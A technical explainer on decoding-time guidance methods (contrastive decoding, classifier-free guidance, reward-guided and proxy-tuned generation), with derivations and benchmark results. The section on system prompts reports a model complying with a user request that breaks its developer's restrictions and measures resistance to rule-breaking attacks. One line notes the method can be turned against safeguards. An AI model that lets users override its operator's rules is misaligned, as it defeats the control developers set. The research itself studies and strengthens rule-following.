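More recently, *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses the subtraction only to generate training data, so the models trained on it don't need the subtraction when they generate text. The strong model is tuned to follow instructions, and the weak one is the same model before tuning, so the difference between them isolates what tuning added. The models trained on the resulting text can have any size or design.

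### Extrapolating to a larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain more precisely why the subtraction works. In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, they prove that, under one strong assumption, the subtraction gives the prediction of a much larger, hypothetical model.

The assumption is that each token's logit changes in a straight line as the logarithm of the model's size increases. The line can rise for one token and fall for another. Write x for the logarithm of a model's size, and a + b × x for a token's logit. Putting the strong and weak models into the weighted formula gives

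(1 + w) × (a + b × x_strong) − w × (a + b × x_weak) = a + b × (x_strong + w × (x_strong − x_weak))

The right-hand side has the same form as the logit of a single model, further along the same line. Converting its logarithm back into a size gives

size of hypothetical model = strong size × (strong size / weak size)^w

Chang and colleagues state the theorem using a temperature T for the weak model, where T corresponds to 1 + 1/w in the notation here. For the 65-billion-parameter and 1.5-billion-parameter models above, the hypothetical model has about 170 billion parameters at w = 0.25, 430 billion at w = 0.5 and 2.8 trillion at w = 1. If the line stays straight a little beyond the larger model's size and then bends, a small weight should help and a large one should harm, which matches the results for the largest model.

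The proof is sound, but its assumption cannot hold at every size. If logits followed straight lines as models grew, the gaps between them would keep widening, and a large enough model would put nearly all the probability on one token at almost every step. Real text has many places where several words are equally good. The theorem also requires T to be above 1, so it does not cover the original method, in which Li and colleagues used 1.0 with one family of models and 0.5 with another.

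The account does explain why the two models should come from the same family. If they were trained on different texts, the subtraction also reverses the weak model's biases. Chang and colleagues give the example of a weak model that mentions Biden much more often than Trump. Subtracting its predictions could make the strong model name the wrong president.

### How the contrast can miss an obvious answer

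The extrapolation has a characteristic failure that Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question clearly point to bees. A tiny model and a large model both give "bees" a high probability, but the large one gives "invertebrates" more probability than the tiny one does. Contrastive decoding extrapolates this increase and ranks "invertebrates" first.

Suppose "bees" and "invertebrates" are the only two tokens, and the logit for "bees" is higher by 5 in the weak model and by 2 in the strong model. The weak model then gives "bees" a probability of 99%, and the strong model gives it 88%. The guided gap between the two logits is 2 + w × (2 − 5), or 2 − 3w.

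| Weight w | Gap in favour of "bees" | "bees" | "invertebrates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | −4 | 2% | 98% |

The two tokens tie at w = 2/3. Above that weight, greedy decoding gives the worse answer, although both models prefer the better one. The plausibility constraint does not remove "invertebrates", because that token has 13.5% of the top token's probability and the cut-off is 10%. A cut-off of 20% would have removed it, but Chang and colleagues warn that strict cut-offs leave little variety in the text.

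The same arithmetic raises the probability of an answer when the weak model is less certain of it than the strong model. If the weak model's gap were 0.4 instead of 5, "bees" would rise from 88% to 94% at w = 0.5. Contrast therefore makes an answer more likely when confidence in it grows with model size and less likely when confidence shrinks, whether or not the answer is correct. This may partly explain why the fully trained 7-billion-parameter guide did harm, since it would have been sure of many easy steps. Chang and colleagues similarly point out that a smaller guide is less likely to answer simple questions correctly, so subtracting its scores penalises fewer obvious answers.

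Their remedy, asymptotic probability decoding, uses models of intermediate sizes to check whether a trend is levelling off. It extrapolates probabilities, which can approach a limit, instead of logits. Doing this for every token would be slow, so they train the weak model in advance to produce the right correction. On two of their tests, a 6.9-billion-parameter model using this method predicted the correct text roughly as well as, or better than, an unguided 12-billion-parameter model from the same family.

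### The same model with and without the prompt

In classifier-free guidance, the program runs the base model with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerates the difference:

guided logit = prompted logit + w × (prompted logit − unprompted logit)

Classifier-free guidance uses the weighted contrastive formula, with the prompted run as the strong model and the unprompted run as the weak one. Papers usually report the weight as gamma, which equals 1 + w, so a published gamma of 1.5 is w = 0.5 here, and a gamma of 1 means no guidance. Context-aware decoding applies the formula to a supplied document instead of a prompt. Similar formulas appear in diffusion language models and in looped models, which pass a text through the same layers several times.

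The name "classifier-free guidance" comes from image generation. An earlier method steered the image with a separate classifier, which scored how well the image matched the description. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the description given the image is proportional to the image's probability given the description divided by its probability without the description. One model can compute both of the image's probabilities, so the separate classifier is unnecessary.

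Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied the method to ordinary language models in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. A language model can continue any text, so it doesn't need the special training that an image generator needs to work without a description. They left most of the prompt out of the second run. With the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", the difference between the runs favoured words such as "dragons" and "Cathedral" and disfavoured "1913" and "Queensland".

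Sanchez and colleagues tested 15 models on nine benchmarks at w = 0.5. All 15 improved on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. LLaMA-7B rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% of PaLM-540B, which has almost 80 times as many parameters. But all 15 got worse on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and the researchers could not explain why. The four LLaMA models also lost between 1.5 and 3.3 points on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

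The paper also reports that guidance does about as well as doubling the model's size, which takes a similar amount of computation. Five of nine benchmarks showed no statistically significant difference between the two, while guidance did better on two and the larger model did better on two. Finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than showing that the two perform equally, so the result supports only the claim that they are roughly comparable.

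Code generation needed a lower weight. A 350-million-parameter model solved 11.0% of programming tasks on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at w = 0.1 and 8.6% at w = 1. With 100 attempts per task, it solved 22.0% without guidance, and every weight tested lowered that rate. Guidance concentrates probability on fewer tokens, which can improve a single attempt but makes repeated attempts less varied.

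### Making instructions hold

The second run can also use a different prompt, called a negative prompt, to steer the output away from what that prompt would produce. Sanchez and colleagues used this to make a chatbot follow its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The main run used an edited system prompt, such as an instruction to respond sadly, and the second run used the default one. At w = 2, people judged that the guided answer followed the system prompt better in 75% of comparisons, and it stayed just as relevant to the user's question. Relevance fell from w = 3. The study collected 611 votes across six weights, or roughly 100 per weight.

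Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the more practical problem of getting models to follow system prompts. Developers use these prompts to set rules, but models often stop following the rules or let a user override them. In one example, a developer restricts an assistant to writing sales emails, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct still complies when a user asks it to email Apple's chief executive for help with cancelling a subscription.

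They ran this model with and without the system prompt, added a plausibility constraint with a cut-off of 0.1, and tried ten weights from 0.1 to 1. On tests that try to distract the model with many examples of an unrelated task, the pass rate rose from 63.3% to as much as 78.8%. On instructions that a program can check exactly, it rose from 66.6% to 77.2%. On attacks from a game in which players try to make a model break its rules, it rose from 55.4% to 61.0%, although the margins of error overlap. On another set of rule-following tests, the best result was only 1.7 points above the baseline. These results slightly overstate the improvement because each uses the best of the ten weights, chosen on the test itself.

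Training worked better than guidance when Mu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on realistic system prompts and on pairs of good and bad answers. Without guidance, the tuned model passed 81.3% of the distraction tests and 77.8% of the attack tests. Adding guidance improved its score by at most about two or three points on any benchmark. Guidance seems to amplify the model's existing tendency to obey the system prompt, so it has less to add once training has strengthened that tendency.

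### Testing the explanation in models that describe images

Models that take images as input sometimes mention objects that are not in the image, an error known as object hallucination. Several methods try to reduce it with the weighted contrastive formula. The strong prediction comes from the model with the proper input, and the weak one comes from the same model with a damaged input that should make it hallucinate more. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the image. Subtracting the weak prediction is supposed to remove the hallucinated content.

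All three have improved scores on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" in which half of the correct answers are "Yes". Two research groups have tested whether the subtraction causes the improvement, and both concluded that the improvement does not come from removing hallucinations.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found two other causes. One is the plausibility constraint. Many of the published comparisons sample answers at random, which is a poor way to answer a yes-or-no question. In their example, a model asked about a cell phone gives the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. The constraint removes "Yes" because 8.8% is just under the cutoff, a tenth of 91.2%, and the answer is then always right even without the contrast.

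They checked this by sampling with the constraint but without the subtraction, which gave between half and nearly all of VCD's improvement across three models and three kinds of question. For one model, accuracy on randomly chosen objects was 83.8% with plain sampling, 85.4% with the constraint alone and 86.6% with VCD. On objects chosen to be misleading, accuracy was 75.1%, 76.3% and 76.4%, respectively. On four other benchmarks, the constraint alone beat both VCD and SID on every score.

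The other cause Yin and colleagues identify is a general push towards "Yes". A model given a noisy image tends to answer "No", so subtracting its prediction raises the probability of "Yes" for every question. With greedy decoding, this raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on a set of images where the model had been answering "Yes" too rarely, but lowered it from 80.9% to 78.0% on another set where the model already answered "Yes" too often. A crude rule that chose "Yes" whenever the two probabilities were close scored 89.6% on the first set, one percentage point higher than VCD.

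### Looking for a hallucination signal

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether the subtraction can tell a hallucination from a correct answer. They took all the POPE questions to which one model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, answered "Yes". In the VCD runs, 3,453 of these answers were correct and 257 were hallucinations. For each answer, they calculated how far the contrast moved it towards "No". They then computed the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination moves further towards "No" than a randomly chosen correct answer does. The AUC is 0.5 for a method that cannot distinguish the two and 1 for a perfect one.

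| Method | AUC | Average shift towards "Yes", hallucinations | Average shift towards "Yes", correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

The shifts are in units of log-odds. VCD's AUC was indistinguishable from chance, and the method pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "Yes". A larger weight would have pushed them even further. To check that their test could detect a real effect, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial shift from the model's internal information about whether the object was present, and its AUC was above 0.88.

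SID provides a modest but useful signal, because it moves correct answers towards "Yes" by 1.5 more than it moves hallucinations. Bendre and colleagues dismiss the relationship as too weak because hallucination explains under 3% of the variation in the shift. That figure is misleadingly low, since only 7% of the "Yes" answers were hallucinations and such a small group cannot account for much of the total variation. The practical criticism still holds, because SID pushes both groups in the same direction.

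They next replaced each method's shifts with their average, so every question received the same shift. If the individual shifts carried useful information, accuracy should have fallen. Instead, it rose from 85.04% to 86.48% with VCD and from 85.89% to 86.43% with SID, while with ICD it fell by 0.11 points. The best constant shift they found reached 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding without guidance. They chose that constant on the test questions, so the comparison with each method's own average is fairer.

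In the last control, Bendre and colleagues kept the plausibility constraint but replaced the contrast with random numbers that had the same average and spread. The score on the CHAIR benchmark is the percentage of the model's full descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the image.

| Method | Descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% |
| VCD | 57.2% |
| Noise matched to VCD | 51.4% |
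| SID | 51.8% |
| Noise matched to SID | 51.5% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% |
| Greedy choice | 50.0% |

Noise contains no information about the image, and differences of about two points mean little with 500 images, so noise's small lead over the constraint alone is probably chance. But VCD's real contrast did almost six points worse than noise, and greedy decoding also had the fewest hallucinations on the other two models tested. The question-by-question analysis covers only one model and one benchmark, and CHAIR recognises only 80 kinds of object. Even so, the two studies used different controls and reached the same conclusion, that these methods do not work for the reason given.

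### How far the criticism applies to text

The rise from 51.0% to 57.7% on mathematics problems must come from the subtraction, not the plausibility constraint. O'Brien and Lewis compared contrastive decoding with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The constraint never removes that token, so adding the constraint alone to greedy decoding would have left every answer unchanged.

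They also tested the constraint alone in a setting where it could affect the result, by sampling several answers to each problem and taking the most common one. It helped with a single sampled answer but not when they sampled several. With 20 answers, the full method raised accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0%.

A general push towards one answer is also an unlikely explanation, because the answer to a GSM8K problem can be any number, so there is no equivalent of favouring "Yes". The effect also depends on what the program subtracts. When O'Brien and Lewis used the strong model itself as the guide, after showing it examples of wrong solutions, accuracy reached only 52.0%, and the fully trained 7-billion-parameter guide lowered accuracy. If any disturbance of the logits were enough, these guides should have helped as well. This evidence is indirect, because the disturbances differed in size and no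 control replaced the contrast with random noise.

In Mu and colleagues' work on system prompts, the pass rate on the distraction tests rose from 68.5% at w = 0.1 to 78.8% at w = 0.6. The constraint cannot have produced that rise, because they kept its cut-off fixed across the weights.

The early results on free-form writing are more open to the criticism. Li and colleagues compared their method mainly with random sampling and did not test sampling with the constraint alone. When they used GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia passages and sampled from the contrast scores instead of searching for the best ones, the output resembled human text slightly less than nucleus sampling's did (0.85 compared with 0.87). The contrast did improve on greedy choice, which produced almost entirely repetitive text. It is unclear how much of the human judges' preference for the method came from the contrast and how much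 from avoiding unlikely tokens.

The reasoning results also come from models without any tuning, and O'Brien and Lewis themselves asked for tests on larger, tuned ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, supply some for classifier-free guidance. They used greedy choice and the words "OUTPUT ERROR" as the negative prompt, and applied guidance to every token at w = 0.5. These are average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming:

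| Model | No guidance | Guidance on every token |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.7 | 65.2 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.8 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 | 86.0 |

The weakest model gained the most and the strongest lost 2.7 points. The harm seems to come from guiding tokens that the model already predicted with high confidence. On a set of competition math problems, guiding only those tokens lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 73.8% to 71.7%, whereas guiding only the low-confidence ones raised it to 78.3%.

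Some of the gain for DeepSeek-R1-7B may have little to do with what the negative prompt contains. With greedy decoding, the model repeated itself on a set of difficult science questions and scored 29.3%. Guidance on uncertain tokens raised the score to 51.5%. Any disturbance that broke the repetition might have recovered part of that difference. A comparison with matched noise, like the one for image descriptions, would show how much.

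## Steering with reward models and small tuned models

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. It provides a direct judgement of answer quality, which contrastive methods lack. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, adjusting it until that answer usually scores higher. They normally use the scores to retrain the language model, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reward-guided generation instead leaves the language model unchanged and applies the scores while the model generates text.

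### The distribution that reward guidance aims for

A search for the highest reward alone could end in strange text that happens to score well. Both retraining and guidance therefore balance reward against distance from the base model. For a given prompt, the goal is the distribution over complete answers that maximises

expected reward − (1/w) × KL divergence from the base model

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) write the goal this way in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, using beta for w. Many other papers use beta for 1/w, so their beta shrinks as guidance gets stronger.

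This problem has an exact solution. Write p(y) for the base model's probability of a complete answer y, r(y) for its reward and g(y) for its guided probability. Multiplying the goal by w does not change which g is best, and gives the sum over all answers of

g(y) × [w × r(y) − log(g(y) / p(y))]

Now define t(y) = p(y) × exp(w × r(y)) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(w × r(y)) over all answers, so that t sums to one. Taking logarithms gives w × r(y) = log t(y) − log p(y) + log Z. With this in the bracket, the terms in p cancel and the whole sum becomes

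log Z − KL divergence of g from t

Only the second term depends on g. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is g = t:

guided probability of an answer = base probability × exp(w × reward) / Z

The reward-tilted distribution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(w × reward), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the base model writes a curt answer with reward 0 90% of the time and a helpful answer with reward 2 10% of the time, the helpful answer's probability rises to 23% at w = 0.5, 45% at w = 1 and 86% at w = 2.

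With real texts, nobody can compute Z. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different answers of 100 tokens. Generating one token at a time does not avoid the problem, because the exact rule for the next token is

guided probability of a token is proportional to base probability × average of exp(w × final reward)

The average covers every way the base model might finish the text after that token. Rashid and colleagues point out that the number of terms grows exponentially with the length of the text. Practical methods replace the average with something that takes less computation, and they differ mainly in which substitute they use.

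### ARGS, step by step

The simplest replacement is an ordinary reward model's score for the unfinished text. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use it in this algorithm:

1. The base model scores every possible next token, and the program keeps the k most likely ones.
2. The program appends each of these candidates in turn to the text so far, and the reward model scores the k resulting texts.
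3. For each candidate, the program adds w times the reward to the base model's score.
4. In the greedy version, the candidate with the highest total wins. In the sampling version, the program divides the totals by a temperature, applies softmax and draws a token at random.
5. The program adds the chosen token to the text and returns to step 1 until the text reaches the required length.

Step 1 resembles the plausibility constraint in contrastive decoding but is looser. It always keeps k candidates, even when the base model gives one token 99% of the probability, so a very unlikely token can still be chosen if its reward is large enough. Step 2 takes the most compute, since k = 10 means running the reward model ten times per token.

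Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, using a reward model that identified the preferred answer in about 75% of held-out pairs. At w = 1.5 and k = 10, the average reward was 19.6% higher than with greedy choice. The same reward model steered and scored the text, so the score was likely to rise. GPT-4, as an outside judge, rated the guided answer better or equal in 64% of comparisons.

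The average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a large weight favours short-term reward. A token that raises the score of the unfinished text may lead to a finished text with a lower score. Over-optimization alone would not explain the fall, because the reward that fell was the same one used for guidance.

### Why scores for unfinished text can be arbitrary

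Rashid and colleagues prove that training a reward model on complete answers does not determine how it scores incomplete ones. The training loss compares the scores of two complete answers, so it is the same for any two reward models that give complete answers the same scores, even if they score incomplete answers differently.

In the proof, the score of an answer is the sum of its tokens' contributions, and many different sets of contributions can give the same total. If a three-token answer should score 3, the contributions could be 1, 1 and 1. They could also be 0, 0 and 3, in which case guidance has no effect until the last token, or 10, −10 and 3, in which case guidance pushes hard for the first token and hard against the second.

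The weight multiplies accidental differences in score along with meaningful ones. If two equally good candidates have scores that differ by 2, w = 1.5 changes the odds between them by a factor of e^3, or about 20.

The theorem shows that the scores may be arbitrary, but a real network might still carry over some of what it learned from finished texts. To check, Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of summaries and cut three quarters of the pairs short. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair, and the researchers compared these choices with the reward model's. Leaving out ties, their choices matched the model's on 80% of the full-length pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of those cut to 25%, 50% and 75% of their length, which is no better than chance.

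This evidence is weak because it comes from only about ten pairs at each length. *TreeBoN* (2024) supports the same conclusion, reporting little correlation between a reward model's scores for the first third of a response and for the whole, even when the partial text ended at a natural break. But the scores for partial text cannot be pure noise, because ARGS improves on unguided text.

### Training the guide on unfinished text

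One remedy is to train the guide on partial texts, since those are what it will have to score. In reward-augmented decoding (Deng and Raffel, 2023), the reward model learns to predict the full text's score from each partial text. Controlled decoding (Mudgal et al., 2024) has the base model finish many partial texts, scores the results with an ordinary reward model, and trains the guide to predict the average score.

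Rashid and colleagues' own fix, PARGS, trains on pairs as usual but also cuts both answers to the same length and labels the start of the better answer as the better start. With unlimited data, the difference between the scores of two partial texts gives the log-odds that the first grows into the preferred answer. PARGS uses the same next-token rule as ARGS but normally samples instead of choosing greedily.

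They compared the methods using a separate reward model that had not steered any of the text:

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling without guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 |
| ARGS (greedy) | 1.57 | −0.97 |
| PARGS (greedy) | 2.06 | −0.97 |
| PARGS (sampling) | 2.36 | −0.88 |
| Best of ten unguided answers | 2.20 | 0.17 |

The standard errors are mostly about 0.2. The fairest test of the repair is the comparison between the two greedy rows, which shows a gain of about 0.5 on summaries and none on dialogue. GPT-4 rated the sampling version above ARGS for 73% of summaries. In dialogue, generating ten answers and keeping the best did far better than any form of guidance, though it requires ten full generations.

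The weight still needs tuning after the repair. In a separate test on summaries with ten candidates per token, the average reward rose from −0.02 at w = 0.5 to 3.88 at w = 1.5 and w = 2, then fell to 2.65 at w = 2.5. With 15 candidates, the average reward was still rising at w = 2.5.

### Average ending or best ending

In the follow-up *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove that PARGS can still score the start of the best answer too low. Suppose the training data contains three comparisons, in which answer A beats B, B beats C, and B beats D, and that A, C and D all begin with the same words. That shared beginning wins only one of its three comparisons with the beginning of B, so it gets the lower score even though only it leads to A.

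They give a similar example for controlled decoding. One beginning is equally likely to lead to an answer with a reward of 6 or one with a reward of −6, so its average reward is 0. Another always leads to a reward of 4. Controlled decoding prefers the second beginning because its average is higher, and so misses the answer with a reward of 6.

FaRMA scores each partial answer by the best complete answer it could lead to. It alternates between training on ordinary comparisons of finished answers and moving each partial answer's score towards the highest score among its one-token extensions. This gradually carries the best final reward back to the beginning. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, no partial answer can score higher than the beginning of the best answer.

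However, under the KL-penalised goal, the boost for a beginning depends on the average of exp(w × final reward) over its possible endings, rather than on the average or best reward. For the example with rewards of 6 and −6, this is about 202 at w = 1, compared with 55 for the certain reward of 4, so the risky beginning gets the bigger boost. Below a weight of about 0.34, the certain reward gets the bigger boost. In general, the exact rating is close to the average reward when w is small and to the best reward when w is large. Rashid and colleagues argue that a rating should not depend on the base model at all, which suits a search for the highest reward better than a goal that penalises distance from the base model.

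FaRMA's clearest advantage is speed, since one run of its reward model scores the whole vocabulary. FaRMA took 5 minutes to generate 100 summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, while PARGS took 31 and ARGS took 32. Its average reward was 2.05, about the same as for retrained models, compared with 1.56 for PARGS, 1.46 for ARGS and 0.98 for the unguided model. PARGS's advantage over ARGS on summaries, which was large in the 2024 paper, was only 0.10 here, smaller than the standard errors of 0.15 to 0.19.

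### A language model as the reward model

In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) also score the whole vocabulary at once, using a language model as the reward model. An answer's reward is the sum of the log probabilities this model gives to its tokens. They train the model on ordinary preference pairs to give preferred answers higher sums. Guidance then multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the reward model's probability raised to the power w, the p × q^w form from the discussion of geometric mixtures.

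Xu and colleagues prove that a sum of log probabilities can represent the same preferences as any reward. Subtracting the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all answers to a prompt shifts the reward of every answer by the same amount. This leaves the preferences unchanged and turns the reward into the logarithm of a valid probability distribution.

The proof applies only to complete answers, so multiplying token by token is still an approximation, for the reason Chan and colleagues demonstrated with the example of physicists and authors. As with any unclipped product, the guide can also rule out a token on its own.

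A reward model of this kind with 7 billion parameters can steer a language model with 70 billion. A user can also combine several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and give each its own weight. *UniARM* (2026) describes an alternative called PARM, which blends parameters within a single reward model according to the user's priorities.

### The difference that tuning makes

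A reward model is unnecessary if someone has already tuned a small language model for the wanted behaviour. The guide can then be the difference between that model and its untuned version:

guided logit = large model's logit + w × (tuned small logit − untuned small logit)

This is the proxy tuning formula. *DExperts* has the same form, but the small model it subtracts was trained on unwanted text. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and only three tokens can follow. Untuned models often continue a question with another question, so one of the three is "What". These logits are invented:

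| Token | Large untuned | Small untuned | Small tuned | Difference | Guided, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 2 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 4 |
| "Sydney" | 0 | 1 | 3 | +2 | 2 |
| "What" | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

On its own, the large model gives "What" a probability of 71% and "Canberra" 26%. The tuned small model answers the question but favors the wrong city, giving "Sydney" 71%. Guidance raises "Canberra" to 87%. The small model already preferred "Sydney" before tuning, so subtracting the untuned model's predictions cancels that preference and leaves only the tendency to answer the question.

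The cancellation works only if tuning raised both cities equally. If it had raised "Sydney" by 3 instead of 2, the cities would tie at w = 2, and the answer would be wrong at any higher weight.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* notes that, at w = 1, the formula can be regrouped as the tuned small model plus the difference between the large and small untuned models, which is a form of contrastive decoding. The small models can come from a different family as long as they share the large model's vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by combining predictions for single bytes instead of tokens. Its method steered Llama-3.1-8B with a tuned and an untuned OLMo model of 1 billion parameters, and the combination consistently beat both Llama-3.1-8B and the tuned OLMo model.

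The difference is also an implicit reward. If tuning had worked perfectly, the tuned model would be the reward-tilted version of the untuned one, and the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities would be the reward, up to scale and a constant. Zhou, Liu and colleagues argue in *Weak-to-Strong Search* that this ratio is meaningful for unfinished text too. For a perfectly tuned model, which real tuning only approximates, the ratio correctly accounts for all possible endings, whereas an ordinary reward model might not.

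The same kind of difference can also be turned against a model's safeguards.

### ProxyThinker's test of the weight

*ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to models that reason about images. The small experts had 7 billion parameters and had been trained with reinforcement learning to check and correct their own reasoning. The large model, Qwen2.5-VL, had 32 billion parameters and no such training.

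At w = 0.5, the expert OpenVLThinker raised the large model's accuracy on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, from 38.4% to 40.8%. The expert itself scored only 25.3%, so it is unlikely to have supplied the answers. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with full reinforcement learning scored 40.5%. On MMMU, which depends more on factual knowledge, all three experts tested lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Results with a 72-billion-parameter model were less consistent, and OpenVLThinker lowered its MathVision score by 1.9 points.

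An expert's own score poorly predicted how much it helped the larger model. In a separate test of spatial reasoning, a small expert trained on worked examples scored 61.0% but lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 0.2 points. Another, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 58.4% and raised the larger model's accuracy by 3.6 points.

Xiao and colleagues then tried every weight from 0.1 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, with two experts and two benchmarks. Weights from 0.1 to 1.0 could give noticeable gains over the unguided model. With the expert VL-Rethinker, the best weight gave 40.3% on MathVision, compared with 39.2% at the default of 0.5, but they chose that weight using the test questions themselves. As the weight approached 1.5, the large model's advantage was mostly lost and accuracy moved towards the small expert's own score, which was 32.3% for VL-Rethinker on MathVision.

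Xiao and colleagues plot the small expert's score as the result at infinite weight, but the formula does not approach the expert's predictions as w grows. At large w, greedy choice picks the token that tuning raised the most, even if the expert gives it a low probability. The formula matches the expert's predictions exactly only when w = 1 and the large model and the untuned small model make identical predictions. Weights well above 1.5 could therefore do worse than the expert.

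### Searching instead of adding logits

Zhou and colleagues use the same difference but leave the large model's probabilities unchanged. Their program keeps a few partial texts and has the large model write several short continuations of each. It scores each extended text by how much more probable it is under the tuned small model than under the untuned one, keeps the best few, and repeats.

The method has no weight w. More continuations and shorter chunks make the steering stronger, and Zhou and colleagues warn that too much steering can cause over-optimization. But a bad guide can only choose among chunks the large model wrote. The models don't need to share a vocabulary, and the method works even when only the large model's text is available.

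AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's. A pair of 7-billion-parameter models, which scored about 10% themselves, raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the search with one that can return to earlier branches, which raised the summarisation reward of Llama3-8B from 1.89 to 2.19.

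### Changing the strength of alignment without retraining

When the tuned and untuned models are the same size, developers can use the difference between them to adjust the strength of the tuning. They have to choose the strength of the KL penalty before they tune a model, and trying another value normally means tuning it again. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows how to try other values without retuning.

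If the tuned model is the untuned one multiplied by exp(reward / β), where β is the penalty used in training, then a model tuned with the penalty β/w would be

untuned probability × (tuned probability / untuned probability)^w

after rescaling. This is a geometric mixture of the two models, in which weights above 1 correspond to a weaker penalty than the one used in training. The result is exact for complete answers, but the program applies it token by token, which is exact only at 0 and 1.

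To test the approximation, Liu and colleagues compared the mixtures with models retrained at different penalties. On Reddit summaries, they tried weights from 0.5 to 10 and had another language model judge the results on 1,000 prompts. The mixtures and the retrained models generally gave similar results, even at weights above 1, and both showed that the original penalty had been too strong. Since running two models doubles the time and memory needed, Liu and colleagues suggest using the mixture to find a good penalty and then retraining once.

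Another model was tuned to rewrite arguments about student debt without adding new claims. At w = 0.011, it invented a claim about low-income borrowers. At w = 2, it kept to the arguments it was given. At w = 5, it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters. The copying is a sign of an imperfect reward, since copied text adds no claims but doesn't rewrite the argument.

### Alignment-aware decoding

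Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, take the weight to its extreme. Among the tokens that pass a plausibility constraint, their method ignores how probable each one is and chooses the one whose probability rose by the largest factor during tuning. This is the original contrastive decoding rule, including the constraint, with the untuned model as the weak model.

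The method ignores the probabilities because a tuned model keeps some of the untuned model's biases. Suppose the untuned model favours the worse of two answers by 3 in log-odds, and tuning shifts the log-odds by 2 towards the better one. The tuned model still favours the worse answer by 1, but the difference between the two models' log-odds favours the better one by 2. Without the plausibility constraint, the method typically produced degenerate text, as contrastive decoding did. The constraint worked best with cut-offs of about 0.1 to 0.2.

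With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and one set of preference data, the average reward was 8.45 for greedy choice from the tuned model, 10.03 for a fixed-weight combination of the two models and 13.71 for alignment-aware decoding. Human judges preferred alignment-aware decoding to greedy choice in 58.7% of comparisons and to the fixed-weight combination in 70.8%, from a total of 502 judgements across four alternatives. The fixed-weight combination scored well above greedy choice on the reward model but slightly below it in the human ratings.

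The reward depended on which model was subtracted. With an 8-billion-parameter model on the same data, subtracting its own untuned version gave a reward of 19.27. Subtracting a smaller general-purpose model gave 13.08 or 10.88, both below the 13.64 from greedy decoding. The method works for models tuned directly on preference pairs, but gave mixed results for models tuned by reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, where the difference between the tuned and untuned versions reflects people's preferences less reliably.

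## What happens to the text when the weight is too high

When the weight is too high, the text may become ungrammatical or repetitive, its answers may be wrong, repeated attempts may all come out alike, or the text may have more of the desired quality than the user asked for. These problems don't all begin at the same weight, and a test for one can miss the others.

### From one odd word to a broken text

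The damage starts when guidance promotes a token that the base model gives a very low probability. Every guide makes errors in its scores, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, some of those errors are likely to be large. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the largest is typically about 4.4. At w = 0.5, that error makes its token about 9 times as likely relative to a token with no error. At w = 3, the factor is about 540,000, so a token that the base model gives one chance in a million can compete with sensible words. Real errors are less regular than this, but the factor still grows exponentially with w.

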